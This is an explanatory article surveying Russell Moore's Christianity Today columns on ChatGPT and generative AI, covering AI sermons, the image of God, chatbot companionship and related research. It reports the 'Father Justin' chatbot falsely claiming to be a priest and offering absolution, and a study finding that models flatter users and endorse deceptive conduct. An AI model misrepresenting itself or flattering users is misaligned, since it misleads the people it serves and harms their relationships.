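# Russell Moore on ChatGPT and generative AI: his Christianity Today columns and newsletter since 2023

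## Who Russell Moore is and what he means by the image of God

Russell Moore (born 1971) is an American evangelical theologian and ethicist who writes for Christianity Today, the magazine that the evangelist Billy Graham founded. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress the authority of the Bible and the need for personal conversion. Moore has written repeatedly about chatbots, and about generative AI more widely, since January 2023, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chatbots are programs that people talk to in ordinary language, and generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request.

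According to his *Bio*, Russell Moore is an ordained Baptist minister who taught theology and ethics at the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary in Louisville, Kentucky, where he was also provost and dean. He then led the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy body of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. In May 2021 Christianity Today (2021) announced that it was hiring him as a full-time public theologian. He became editor in chief the next year. According to Wikipedia's *Russell D. Moore*, he announced on 24 September 2025 that he was leaving that post to be editor at large and columnist. He wrote the first four pieces listed below while he was still editor in chief.

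In April 2019, while Moore was its president, the ERLC released an Evangelical Statement of Principles on Artificial Intelligence. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) reported that about 65 evangelical leaders initially endorsed the statement's twelve articles. The signatories denied that technology is a moral agent and that AI will ever attain the worth of human beings.

### The newsletter and the main pieces on AI

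Most of the AI pieces began as the lead essay in Moore to the Point, his weekly email newsletter, which also includes podcast news, book and music notes, and readers' lists of what they would take to a desert island. Christianity Today posts the essay alone on its website as a column, with a note that it comes from the newsletter and sometimes with a new headline. In April 2026, subscribers received "Trump's AI Jesus Might Be the Messiah We Need," which the website titled "Trump's AI Jesus Might Be the Messiah We've Been Looking For." Moore also reads a newsletter piece aloud every Monday on his podcast, according to the show notes for an episode of *Moore to the Point*.

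The main pieces up to September 2026 are these:

- 26 January 2023, *AI Might Teach, But It Can't Preach*: on ChatGPT and the sermon.
- 17 May 2024, *A New Era of AI Is Here, and the Church Is Not Ready*: on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and what it means for churches.
- 5 February 2025, *Tech Broligarchs Want Jesus Out of the Way*: on Elon Musk and the political ambitions of technology leaders.
- July/August 2025, a print column on the image of God, which Moore reissued in the newsletter of 3 September.
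- 12 November 2025, a column arguing that chatbots will make people lonelier, which Christianity Today's *CT Daily Briefing* (2025) announced that day.
- 18 February 2026, *Your Understanding of Calling Is About to Change Radically*: on work and vocation.
- 15 April 2026, *Trump's AI Jesus Might Be the Messiah We Need*: on an AI-generated image that the president posted.
- May 2026, a column on Pope Leo's encyclical.
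- 6 August 2026, *How to Stop Technology from Rotting Your Brain*: on keeping the ability to think.
- 16 September 2026, *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*: on company heads who warn that their own systems are nearly beyond control.

The archive on Russell Moore's website showed no later column on AI as of late November 2026, when its newest entry was a list of his favorite books of the year. This is only weak evidence that he wrote none, because the archive's recent entries also omit the August and September columns.

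### The exam question and the argument

Moore's other columns rely on his print column of July/August 2025. He does not normally put his magazine columns in the newsletter, but he included this one because Christianity Today was holding a subscription sale that week.

*Moore to the Point 9-3-25* starts with an exam question that Moore (2025) gave his Christian ethics students at Southern Seminary nearly twenty years earlier. He asked them to imagine a great-grandson, Joshua, serving as a pastor in what had once been the Southern Baptist Convention and was now the "Galactic Immersionist Federation". Aiden, a little boy from the church's summer program, asks Joshua how he can become a Christian. He is sorry for his sins, believes in Jesus and hopes for heaven, but he is a manufactured boy, with a body of cloned human parts and a generative AI mind. The students had to say what Pastor Joshua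 should do.

Moore cared less about the students' answers than about how they reached them. He wanted a case for which nobody had a slogan ready. Christianity Today mentioned in 2019 that he used to ask students about baptizing robots or cyborgs, so he didn't invent the exam later, though the term "generative AI" is surely wording from 2025.

From Aiden he moves to the image of God (in Latin, *imago Dei*), the teaching in Genesis 1:27 that God made human beings in his own image and likeness. The argument runs roughly as follows:

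1. Christians usually try to identify the part of a person that bears the image, and they name moral accountability, the ability to form relationships, or reason.
2. Human beings are not the only morally accountable creatures. Paul tells the Corinthians that they will judge angels (1 Corinthians 6:3).
3. The ability to form relationships is a doubtful mark now that people fall in love with chatbots.
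4. Reason is not exclusively human either. The Serpent in Eden is "crafty" (Genesis 3:1), and Paul warns of the Devil's "schemes" (Ephesians 6:11).
5. After Genesis, no biblical writer defines the image further until the New Testament, and there Paul points to a person: Jesus is "the image of the invisible God" (Colossians 1:15).
6. Jesus shared human flesh, suffering and death. To be human is therefore not a matter of anything that people can weigh, quantify, upload or download.
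7. So the church is unready for AI chiefly because Christians do not understand what a human being is. Their ignorance of chatbots matters much less.

Moore rejects the belief that a human life is a flow of data. He quotes the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff on people who assume that whatever is not yet code can become code, as a vinyl record becomes a streaming file. Months earlier, in *Moore to the Point 02-05-2025*, he had criticized the technologist Ray Kurzweil, who speaks of uploading his consciousness and who, when asked whether God exists, answered "Not yet." Moore complains that his fellow Christians have partly conceded the point. If the image of God is a function, then anything that performs the function has a claim to the image, including a machine that engineers build to perform it.

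This is an effective warning to churches, but the argument has gaps. The weakest part is Moore's case against defining the image of God as relationship. He can cite biblical passages about angels and the Devil when he discusses accountability and reason, but his only evidence about relationship is that people fall in love with chatbots. That shows people can love, but it doesn't show that chatbots can.

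Moore's argument also depends on an unstated premise, that only human beings bear the image of God. If angels or the Serpent can reason, then reason does not set human beings apart from every other creature, but Moore needs this further premise to conclude that reason has nothing to do with the image. He does not argue for it, and not every Christian has accepted it. Thomas Aquinas, who located the image in the intellect, held that angels bear it more perfectly than humans do, so the Serpent's ability to reason is not an objection to his view.

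Moore also brings one capacity back after dismissing the others. Commenting on Romans 1:20, where Paul writes that creation makes God's invisible attributes plain, he suggests that something in human beings is meant to resonate with the awe and mystery of the world and to recognize someone behind it. This capacity is harder to measure than reasoning. An infant does not obviously have it, and a chatbot can write fluently about awe.

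### What Pastor Joshua should do

Moore never says what Joshua should tell the boy. He writes that the world is about to ask what it means to be human, calls this a final examination for everyone, and ends by saying that a robot can give an answer but the church should point to a Person. The British newspaper Evangelicals Now reprinted the essay a week later as *What must AI do to be saved?*, though the essay doesn't fully answer that question. Moore had said that the exam was a test of method, but a method should give Joshua some direction. If Joshua sends the boy away, he may be refusing the gospel, the message that God reconciles people to himself through Jesus, to someone it was meant for. If he baptizes him, he may be baptizing a machine. Moore himself hesitates between calling the boy "him" and "it".

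The essay still contains the basis for an answer. Moore cites Hebrews 2:14–15, in which Jesus takes on flesh and blood to free people from the power of death. In the next verse, which Moore does not quote, Jesus comes to help the offspring of Abraham, not angels. Angels are intelligent and, on Moore's reading, accountable, but this rescue is not for them. The rescue depends on kinship, since Christ saves those whose nature he shares. If that is what it means for the image to be a "who", then a chatbot does not bear the image, however well it reasons, because it has no flesh for Christ to have shared.

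Aiden is a harder case because the boy's body consists of cloned human parts, which gives him some claim by descent to be kin. Only his mind is artificial. Moore leaves out this difference when he writes that Joshua may not be born yet "but Aiden is here". By 2025 something like Aiden's mind existed, but without his body, and on the reading of Hebrews just given, the body would make the boy's case a serious one. A theologian might still reply that a human body with an artificial mind is not a human being. That dispute is about how soul and body are related, which Moore does not discuss.

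Moore's appeal to mystery also doesn't help anyone tell a human being from a machine. He says that life has a mystery that technique cannot manipulate. Even if he is right, no one can check for a mystery that no one can measure, and two figures who behave alike will look alike whether or not one of them has it. A reader of the July/August issue raised this practical problem in *Can We Just Ignore It?* (2025), a collection of letters compiled by Kate Lucky. Andrew Cornell of Ontario, answering a different article, imagined a humanoid with fake skin, blood and bones and remarked that people would easily be fooled by it. In another letter, Johan Serré of Belgium preferred to define intelligence as the ability to make righteous choices before God, and called it nonsensical to ascribe that to AI. His definition excludes machines by stipulation, and it makes moral choice the decisive faculty, which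 is the kind of account Moore was trying to get away from.

Moore may not want a test. In 2019 he told the Christian news organization WORLD, in *Artificial intelligence and human dignity*, that there is "something distinctive about humanity created in the image of God", but he did not say what it was. For nearly all purposes, nobody needs to know. Pastors do not examine people for reason or moral agency before baptizing them, and being born human has always been enough. The lack of a definition is a problem only in cases like Aiden's, which Moore himself chose.

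### A Christian defense of reason

Other Christians would keep reason at the center of the image of God. In *Logos-Like Machines*, published in the Catholic magazine Crisis, Philip Primeau (2026) holds that the divine likeness consists in the rational soul and in the intelligence and freedom that people display through it. *Logos* is Greek for both "word" and "reason", and the Gospel of John uses it as a name for Christ. Primeau writes that the Logos shines within the human mind, and that people show its splendor by governing and cultivating the world.

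He argues from this that human beings, as the offspring of a Creator, are creative themselves and make tools that copy and extend parts of nature, as a camera copies the eye. The human intellect is among the noblest things God has made, so it is no surprise that people have long tried to copy it too, and with AI they have produced what Primeau calls a "superficially convincing imitation". He concludes that Christians should have expected AI and should welcome it, "in theory, at least". He concedes that the motives are not pure, noting that Genesis traces metalworking to the line of Cain, and he thinks many of AI's makers are captivated by transhumanism, the project of remaking humanity by technology.

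Like Moore, Primeau says that Christ fulfilled the human calling and that everyone else shares in it. And if the Logos is Christ, Moore's contrast between a "what" and a "who" is much weaker, because the reason that human beings share in already belongs to a person. Moore can also sound like Primeau. In the August 2026 column, which TaxProf Blog's *AI, Your Brain, and Faith* (2026) excerpts at length, he describes technology as part of a human ingenuity that "images God by harnessing creation", which makes imaging God something people do with their abilities.

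Moore's account deals better than Primeau's with people whose abilities are failing. Primeau says that the likeness lies both in having a rational soul and in manifesting intelligence and freedom. Taken literally, that seems to give a newborn, or a woman with advanced dementia, less of the likeness than a healthy adult. Primeau presumably does not believe this, and he could define the likeness by the soul alone, but then manifesting intelligence would add nothing to the definition. Moore's account avoids this problem because someone who has forgotten her own name is as much flesh and blood as she ever was. Moore does not make this argument, although it is probably the strongest one available to him. A reader who works in hospice wrote to the magazine, about dementia, of "acknowledging what's changed and loving what remains".

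Neither man gives Pastor Joshua a way to decide by talking to the boy. Primeau would have him ask whether Aiden has a rational soul, but fluent answers could not settle that, because a good imitation would give them too. With the passage from Hebrews, Joshua could at least look into where the body came from.

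## Whether a chatbot can preach or answer questions of faith

Moore's first column on AI, in January 2023, was about sermons and used an example from a synagogue. A few weeks earlier, Rabbi Josh Franklin of the Jewish Center of the Hamptons, in New York, had preached on the passage in Genesis where Joseph forgives his brothers. According to The Forward's *The rise of the robo-rabbi*, he told the congregation beforehand that he had plagiarized the sermon and challenged them to guess the author. Afterward, he told them ChatGPT had written it, and people gasped.

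The Jerusalem Post and Moore both say the congregation guessed Jonathan Sacks, the former chief rabbi of Britain, who had died in 2020, but Fortune (2023) reported only that they "appeared stumped". Perhaps a few people called out Sacks's name and the rest had no idea. Moore adds that the sermon had "zero human contribution", which isn't quite right, since Franklin had picked the theme of intimacy and typed a series of prompts. Franklin thought the program was no match for a rabbi. He said it lacks *nefesh*, a Hebrew word for soul, and cannot understand what people need to hear.

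### Why Moore says a chatbot can't preach

Moore concedes a good deal at the start. He accepts that a chatbot may write orthodox, biblical and well-argued sermons every week, fitted to a denomination and its preferred Bible translation, or in the style of the Victorian preacher Charles Spurgeon. He also says that his question is not really one of church leadership ethics, so he leaves aside whether a pastor who uses such a sermon deceives anyone. He wants to know what preaching is. Moore argues roughly as follows:

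1. A preacher delivers news. A sermon is therefore more than a motivational talk or a seminar on the Bible, either of which a chatbot could probably produce.
2. The news comes from God. Paul calls himself and his companions "Christ's ambassadors", through whom God makes his appeal (2 Corinthians 5:20).
3. News this grave should come from a human being, in person, and at its best from a fellow redeemed sinner who has grappled with the text.
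4. A chatbot is not a human being, let alone a redeemed one.
5. So a chatbot can't preach.

For the third step, Moore writes that people listening to a sermon are less like researchers than like the parents of a missing soldier, waiting for an officer to come to the door and tell them whether their child is alive or dead. The officer's wording matters somewhat, but nobody should send such news by text or email.

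Moore's comparison with the officer at the door explains why a good text is not enough, but it shows only that a chatbot shouldn't bring the gospel, not that it can't, as he concludes. In the Second World War, American families usually learned of a son's death by telegram, and though this was harsh, they did get the news.

His biblical evidence has the same weakness. Paul wrote the verse about ambassadors in a letter, while he was away from the church he was addressing. In Luke's Gospel, an angel, not a redeemed sinner, brings the shepherds the good news of Jesus' birth. Moore's phrase "at its best" leaves room for this, but then he is claiming only that a fellow sinner is the best of several possible messengers.

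A story from Moore's childhood is more persuasive. When he was about 12, he told his pastor that God might be calling him to the ministry, and the pastor scheduled him to preach three weeks later. The sermon was awful, and he vomited before and after it. But the people listening had taught him in Sunday school, and they prayed for him and saw in him a sign that the gospel had a future. A better-written sermon would have added very little to that.

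None of this settles the case Moore began with. In the Hamptons, Franklin preached a sermon written by ChatGPT, but he delivered it in person to people he knew. Moore's argument rules out a chatbot as a preacher, but it hardly addresses a pastor who preaches a sermon written by one, except in the remark that a preacher should have grappled with the Bible himself.

### Whether a pastor can preach what a chatbot wrote

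Brad East, a theologian at Abilene Christian University, developed that remark into a full argument in Christianity Today's *AI Has No Place in the Pulpit* (2023). In *My latest*, a post on his own site, East called the article a partial response to one the magazine had run a few weeks before.

The earlier article, Christianity Today's *I Used ChatGPT for Six Months to Help My Pastoral Ministry* (2023), was by Yi-Li Lin, a Presbyterian pastor in Taiwan. Lin had used the program to summarize commentaries, draft discussion questions and invent a story of Jesus riding into town on a motorcycle. Lin also typed in notes from daily prayer and had ChatGPT work them into a sermon. Lin conceded that a wholly generated sermon would miss the context of speaker and congregation, but saw room for AI among the people who already help preachers, such as older writers who supply ideas, relatives who correct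 drafts and whoever runs the sound.

In reply, East distinguishes extending a pastor's work from substituting for it. A recording extends a sermon to people who were absent. A chatbot that interprets the passage and drafts the sermon does the pastor's work for him, supposedly to free him for ministry. But East says that study and writing *are* the ministry, and in an interview carried by WYSU (2025) he said that "the drudgery is part of the point". A pastor studies partly so that God will change him, and nobody else can do that studying for him. He also finds out what he thinks by writing.

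East rejects the usual objection that a chatbot is just a tool, like a commentary. He argues that commentaries don't write the sermon, and that each has a living author with his own voice, whereas ChatGPT has none. He also wants church elders to give tired pastors enough time to study, which would remove much of the temptation to use a chatbot.

East makes two arguments, and they rule out different things. Patheos' *The Ethical Problems with AI Sermons* points out that Luther published sermons for every Sunday of the year for local pastors to preach. A pastor who read one aloud failed at his job by East's first argument, because he skipped the study and the writing, but did nothing wrong by the second, because he gave his people a living author's voice. Lin's prayer notes are the reverse case, since Lin had listened to Scripture before the machine assembled anything. Even Moore had help with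 his boyhood sermon, from a book of "sermon starters" his pastor gave him, with outlines and possible applications. East's case weakens as a pastor does more of the study himself.

The philosopher Christian Miller would judge AI sermons by whether the preacher is honest about them, a question Moore had set aside. *A Quarter of Pastors Let AI Write Their Sermons* (Fuller 2026) summarizes a conversation in which Miller called an AI sermon plagiarism if the congregation doesn't know about it. He advised pastors to get help with the form but make the substance their own. East could not accept that advice, because he thinks a preacher discovers the substance while working on the form.

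### How many pastors use AI for sermons

The highest figure comes from the State of AI in the Church survey, run annually by organizations that promote AI in ministry. ChurchTechToday's *2025 State Of AI In The Church National Survey Results Are In* reported that 64% of the leaders who prepare sermons used AI somewhere in the process, up from 43% in 2024. The survey had 594 respondents and did not establish how these leaders used AI. ChurchTechToday's *The 2026 State of AI in the Church*, with 509 responses, again reported 64%, and 46% had not disclosed any AI use to their congregations.

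The organizers recruited respondents at least partly through open invitations, such as the web page for Exponential's *Third Annual National Survey On AI In The Church*, which also offered training in AI, so pastors who like the technology were probably more likely to answer. Lifeway Research's *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a random sample of 1,003 Protestant pastors by telephone in September 2025. Only 10% said they regularly used AI for ministry, and another 32% said they were experimenting with it.

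The best figure for sermons is from the Christian polling firm Barna, which found in 2026 that 24% of pastors use AI to help write or edit them. Barna says this has nearly doubled since 2024, but the 2024 figure, 12%, was for pastors who felt *comfortable* doing so, which is a different question.

Lifeway also gave pastors a list of possible concerns, including one close to Moore's argument, that God has always shared his Word through people and AI isn't a person. This concerned 55% of all the pastors and 66% of the Baptists. More pastors, 84%, worried that AI makes errors, a concern Moore was willing to set aside. Studying Congregations' *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* (2026) reports the Hartford Institute's survey of some 6,000 congregational leaders. About two in three said their congregation used no generative AI, but hardly any of these non-users gave a theological reason. The heaviest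 users were the most likely to set a theological limit, perhaps because people consider such limits only once they have the tool. One heavy user wrote that staff and elders use it a lot but "do not do any sermon work" with it.

### Father Justin and people who ask a chatbot about God

In May 2024 Moore turned from whether a chatbot can preach to whether it can answer a person's questions of faith. He began with the downfall of a robot priest and OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o, a model that could talk, laugh and sing.

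Catholic Answers, a nonprofit in San Diego that explains and defends Catholic teaching, had launched the AI character "Father Justin" that April after six months of testing. Its IT director was "confident that our users will not mistake the AI for a human being", according to the National Catholic Reporter. The character told The Pillar, a Catholic news site, that it had been a priest for 25 years. It responded to the reporter's confession with the words of absolution and agreed that a baby could be baptized with Gatorade in an emergency. Within days Catholic Answers had changed the character to a layman. The organization's president declined to say that the character had been laicized, "because he never was a real priest", as America Magazine (2024) reported.

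Moore mocks them only briefly. He quotes the evangelist D. L. Moody, who told a critic that he preferred his own way of doing evangelism to the critic's way of not doing it. The organization's chief operating officer made a similar defense. Its radio show takes about eight questions a day, while its website gets more than two million visits a month, so most of its contact with people was already impersonal.

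An AI expert, whom Moore does not name, told him that people admit things to a machine that they hide from a person. A patient who lies to the doctor about drinking will be more honest with a chatbot. Likewise, someone who would never ask a Christian "Why do I feel so guilty and ashamed?" may ask a chatbot. Moore thinks of Nicodemus, who came to Jesus with his questions at night. The expert expected people to ask chatbots anyway, and worried that they would get only "spiritually wrong" answers.

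The Gospel Coalition, a network of evangelical churches and writers, tested something close to this in 2025. For The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, testers put seven of the religious questions that people google most, such as "Who is Jesus?", to the free versions of seven chatbots, without any context. Seven Christian scholars graded the answers by hand. A score of 65 or more meant that an answer broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of belief that most churches share, and 80 or more that it also met the network's own Protestant standards. These are the overall scores from a summary by Graham (2025), also titled *AI Christian Benchmark*:

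| Chatbot | Score (of 100) | Where the answers led, according to Graham |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 64 | toward Christian faith |
| Perplexity | 64 | toward Christian faith |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | all sides |
| GPT-4o | 59 | all sides |
| Grok 4 | 52 | away from it |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 | away from it |
| Llama 3.7 | 40 | away from it |

No chatbot reached 65, but the testers say that every one of them can score 100 if the user asks for answers consistent with the Nicene Creed. The test therefore measured the chatbots' default answers rather than what they are able to write. Moore was right in 2023 that a machine could write orthodox text on request. The expert also had reason to worry in 2024, because a person who privately asks a chatbot about faith doesn't know to ask for the Nicene Creed.

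The Gospel Coalition's graders measured agreement with Christian belief, so an even-handed answer, which a Muslim or an undecided reader might prefer, lost points. The Gospel Coalition also says that only human intervention in training can explain such wide differences. That claim is too strong, because the companies don't all use the same data or methods. Companies have since replaced most of these models. The scores also depend a good deal on the test. In June 2026, the *FAI Insights Report* (2026) from Gloo, a company that sells AI to churches, gave five models between 61 and 70 for Christian worldview. Claude Sonnet 4 got 62 on that test, but only 50 from The Gospel Coalition's graders.

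Researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities have proposed another standard. They want a chatbot to recognize when religious help is relevant without assuming that the user wants it, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026). That would suit someone who asks about guilt without mentioning God.

### Unease and the personalized feed

Moore admits that the GPT-4o videos amazed him and also "creeped a lot of us out". He connects this with the uncanny valley, the dread people feel at something almost but not quite human, such as a mannequin. He cites the philosopher Leon Kass, who wrote of "the wisdom of repugnance". On Moore's reading, Kass held that people should ask where their revulsion comes from rather than treat it as an argument, because it may be mere habit or may express a wisdom they can't put into words.

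This is a modest use of the feeling, but it still proves little about chatbots. The uncanny valley depends on an imitation that falls slightly short. A better one would cause no dread, even though there would still be no person behind it. Franklin's congregation apparently noticed nothing odd while he was speaking and gasped only when he named the author. Their gasp supports Moore's argument better than the mannequins do, because they were reacting to who had written the sermon.

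Moore makes a better argument in the same column. He retells a comedian's joke about youth pastors who warn that TikTok is just girls dancing in swimsuits, when the app is only showing them what its algorithm has learned they like. Moore says a feed that fits someone so exactly feels impersonal because all it "knows" is how to market to him. He asks how people will recognize the gospel as another person addressing them if they suspect they are hearing their own data "pitched back to them". This worry applies more to a video feed, or to a chatbot with a long record of its user's conversations, than to the chatbots in the benchmark, several of which gave strangers the same bland opening sentences.

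### Paul's quill and the anonymous tract

In 2023 Moore argued that the gospel had to come from a human being, in person. By 2024 he had loosened this argument, allowing that print, radio and television had also carried the gospel because they kept some connection to a person, "however tenuous". Someone who finds a tract in the street may not know who wrote it, but knows that somebody did. The stricter rule would have been hard to reconcile with Moore's own magazine column and podcast.

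He goes further and is "almost persuaded" that AI is a tool like the quill Paul wrote with, since human beings design the programs and God's Word has power in any format. Naomi Sease Carriker, a Lutheran pastor who uses AI for openings and conclusions but decided against preaching a sermon it had written, asked in the National Catholic Reporter why the Holy Spirit wouldn't work through AI. Moore has no direct answer. He asks whether God can raise up children for Abraham from chatbots, adapting what John the Baptist said about stones. If God can use stones, he can presumably use software, but John did not suggest that stones should preach.

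Moore hesitates because he senses that a tract has a person behind it and a chatbot does not. He doesn't say why the programmers don't count as that person, but there is a good reason. Paul meant each sentence he wrote with the quill, and so did the stranger who wrote the tract. Many people contribute to a chatbot's answer, by designing the program or writing the texts it learned from, but it's possible that none of them meant the sentence the reader sees. Father Justin is the clearest example. The staff of Catholic Answers supplied the articles the chatbot drew on and probably wrote much of its life story, but none of them meant to approve baptism with Gatorade, as the chatbot did.

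## What Moore says chatbots do to friendship, thinking and work

Moore's later columns are about people who use chatbots every day. Christians use the word *formation* for the way habits gradually shape a person's character, attention and desires. Moore thinks chatbots are forming people to prefer agreeable company and to leave their thinking to a machine. He is more hopeful about work, though he expects AI to upend it.

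### Friendship without friction

*Chatbot Companionship Will Make Our Loneliness Crisis Worse* (Moore, 2025) begins with an article in The Atlantic by the journalist Damon Beres about companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, partner or lover. Beres thinks some people want them because they lack friends, and others because they want friends without friction, meaning the differences and tensions that nobody can predict or engineer. Moore agrees that real intimacy depends on this friction. A chatbot that echoes what its users want to hear never disagrees with or hurts them, but for the same reason it can't tell them anything they would rather not know. Moore contrasts it with Jesus in John's Gospel, who knows people thoroughly and still confounds their expectations.

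He sees the same wish behind efforts to produce genetically engineered babies, which would ensure that children had the traits their parents wanted to pass on. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other technology leaders were funding startups that hoped to do this.

Moore says little about why intimacy needs friction. His colleague Mike Cosper gave a reason in Christianity Today's *ChatGPT Announces New Erotica Feature* (2025), an edited interview from the magazine's podcast The Bulletin. Cosper said couples have to get through conflict and misunderstanding to keep or repair their intimacy. Someone who talks mostly to a chatbot gets no practice at this.

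There is good evidence for the echo. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly.

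But companies choose whether their chatbots flatter users. Cheng and her colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with one that did not flatter, so a company could presumably sell a companion that argues. The friction argument would be much weaker against such a companion, and Moore would have to rely on his argument from Isaiah.

### Isaiah's carpenter

In Isaiah 44, a carpenter burns part of a tree to keep warm, carves the rest into a human figure and prays to it, "Deliver me, for you are my god!" Moore reads the idol as a technology that people build to satisfy a spiritual longing. He stresses that it fails to do what it was built for, since its ears can't hear and its mouth can't speak. Whatever seems personal about it comes from the carpenter, who has deceived himself.

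By this argument, a chatbot that constantly disagreed with its user would be no better than one that flattered him, because neither has anybody in it to hear him. The philosopher Brandon Rickabaugh, who took part in the Bulletin interview, said there was "no sentience behind them at all". Moore assumes much the same, and the comparison with an idol fails without that assumption.

The comparison is also loose in places. Unlike Isaiah's idol, a chatbot answers, which makes the self-deception far easier. Moore mentions a closer biblical match, the speaking image of the beast in Revelation 13, but does little with it. Isaiah also puts all the blame on the carpenter who prays to the idol he made. A lonely person gets a chatbot from a company that profits when he believes in it, so some of the blame surely belongs to the company.

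In the interview, Moore said that the idol maker ends up disillusioned, and that he now sees this in people who had trusted a chatbot to tell them what to do. They tell him it seems to be "just giving back to me what I'm expecting". But the carpenter in Isaiah 44 is never disillusioned, and Isaiah says he cannot even ask, "Is there not a lie in my right hand?" The people Moore describes are asking roughly that question, so they are better off than the carpenter.

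### What Moore wants churches to do

Pastors tell Moore about men who have fallen in love with a chatbot, and who say "She understands me better than my wife does." He wants churches to discuss this openly, without laughing at it or treating it as science fiction, because people won't admit to something their church finds freakish. He knows that a pastor who mentions erotic chatbots from the pulpit will hear complaints afterward, but he points out that the New Testament is frank about temple prostitution.

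Altman's announcement that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults from December 2025 prompted the interview. OpenAI postponed the feature to 2026, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Moore was also concerned about Elon Musk's company, which was already selling companions with erotic content for $30 a month. He agreed with the interviewer that this was like dealing drugs, and said such companions have all the problems of digital pornography and add an illusion of emotional connection.

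He also advises offering what a chatbot can't, a community that shares bread and wine and includes people who differ in politics and wealth. This follows from his argument about friction, since people who differ will annoy each other, and a congregation where everyone votes the same way would provide less friction than he hopes.

In *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI*, Moore (2026) later described this as part of a wider change. Citing Axios, he noted that American teenagers have less sex and drink less than they used to, and that casinos are emptier. He thinks "vices of connection" have given way to "vices of isolation", as people watch pornography instead of having sex, smoke marijuana alone instead of going to a bar, and bet online instead of at a poker table. He calls the new vices worse, which is debatable, because someone smoking alone at home is less likely to kill a stranger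 than a drunk driver is. Moore also doesn't show that the people who gave up the old vices took up the new ones.

### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

Researchers can test Moore's prediction, at least over short periods. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), describes a four-week experiment run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The people who spent the most time on it each day were lonelier at the end, depended on it more and socialized less.

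This is only weak support for Moore, because the researchers did not control how long anyone talked, and lonely people may have talked more. On average, participants finished slightly less lonely than they started, though they also socialized a little less. Every group had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

In a parallel OpenAI study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Jason Phang and colleagues (2025) used software to analyze more than 3 million conversations. They found that emotional conversations were rare and that a small group of heavy users accounted for many of them. Most ChatGPT users are not looking for a companion, so Moore's warning applies mainly to the minority who are and to users of companion apps.

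Other researchers have found that chatbots can relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues had people spend about 15 minutes with a companion chatbot. Their loneliness fell about as much as that of people who chatted with another person, and more than that of people who watched videos. In a further experiment, participants got some relief each day for a week. The researchers attributed the effect largely to the feeling of being heard, which Isaiah's carpenter also wanted from his idol. The chatbot's users got that feeling whether or not anything heard them.

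In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot in Reducing Loneliness over Time?*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) assigned about 300 first-semester university students to text daily with another student, text with a chatbot or write a short journal entry for two weeks. The students who texted with a stranger their own age became less lonely. Those who texted with the chatbot, which the researchers had designed to be warm and supportive, did no better than those who kept a journal.

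This last experiment is the best evidence for Moore's advice, since an untrained person helped more than a chatbot built to be a good friend. But it doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone lonelier, which is what his title predicts. His closing paragraphs suggest a different claim, that people who cut themselves off from real community end up alone, whether or not they feel lonely. The first experiment gives a slight hint of that, because people socialized less while feeling a little better. But none of these experiments lasted longer than a month, and a man who says his chatbot understands him better than his wife does may have been talking to it for a year.

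### Brooks's underclass and the neglected gift

Moore began his August 2026 column, *How to Stop Technology from Rotting Your Brain*, with the Pixar film *Wall-E*, in which people lie in floating chairs while robots do everything for them. He then turned to an essay in The Atlantic by his friend David Brooks. In June 2026, Political Wire's *The People Who Will Thrive in the AI Age* quoted Brooks's guiding principle: "When intelligence is plentiful, volition is valuable."

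Brooks expects people who enjoy mental effort to use AI to think more, and everyone else, perhaps most people, to use it to think less. He predicts that the first group will become more productive and happier, while the rest will fall into "a kind of mental underclass" (quoted in The Common Reader's *Will Imagination be the Key to Thriving in the Age of AI?*). Moore calls this group a "cognitive underclass". Belshaw, in *Need for cognition*, agrees that some people have a need to think hard, but thinks the worry is overblown. He also finds it odd that Brooks never discusses neurodiversity, the natural variation in how people's minds work.

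Brooks compares people who like thinking to marathon runners, who could drive the 26.2 miles but want to expand their own capacities. Moore instead bases his case for making the effort on Romans 12, where Paul tells Christians to resist conformity to the age by the renewal of their minds, then immediately adds that they have different gifts and are "members one of another". Moore concludes, in the excerpt on TaxProf Blog, that people who let a gift wither are depriving others of it. He has in mind someone who teaches children at church or inmates in a prison, and who may not think of this as creative work.

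Moore doesn't directly answer the objection that if a chatbot can write a better lesson than a teacher, the teacher serves the children by using it. A possible answer is his observation that he often finds out what he thinks only when someone asks him a particular question. He compares this with Jesus telling the disciples not to prepare their defense in advance, because the Spirit will give them words "in that hour" (Mark 13:11). He adds that such an answer draws on what a person has already learned. In class, a child may ask the teacher something that a generated lesson doesn't cover.

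Moore advises readers who want to look at a buzzing phone during Bible study to tell God so and ask for help. When a passage puzzles them, he suggests that they wait before searching for an answer, let the perplexity "sit with you for a while" and look for similar puzzles they have met before. He won't propose a ban on the technology, because Paul warned the Colossians that rules like "Do not handle, Do not taste, Do not touch" don't stop people from indulging themselves. Rickabaugh was stricter in the Bulletin interview, saying he thought there was a strong case for Christians not buying a ChatGPT license.

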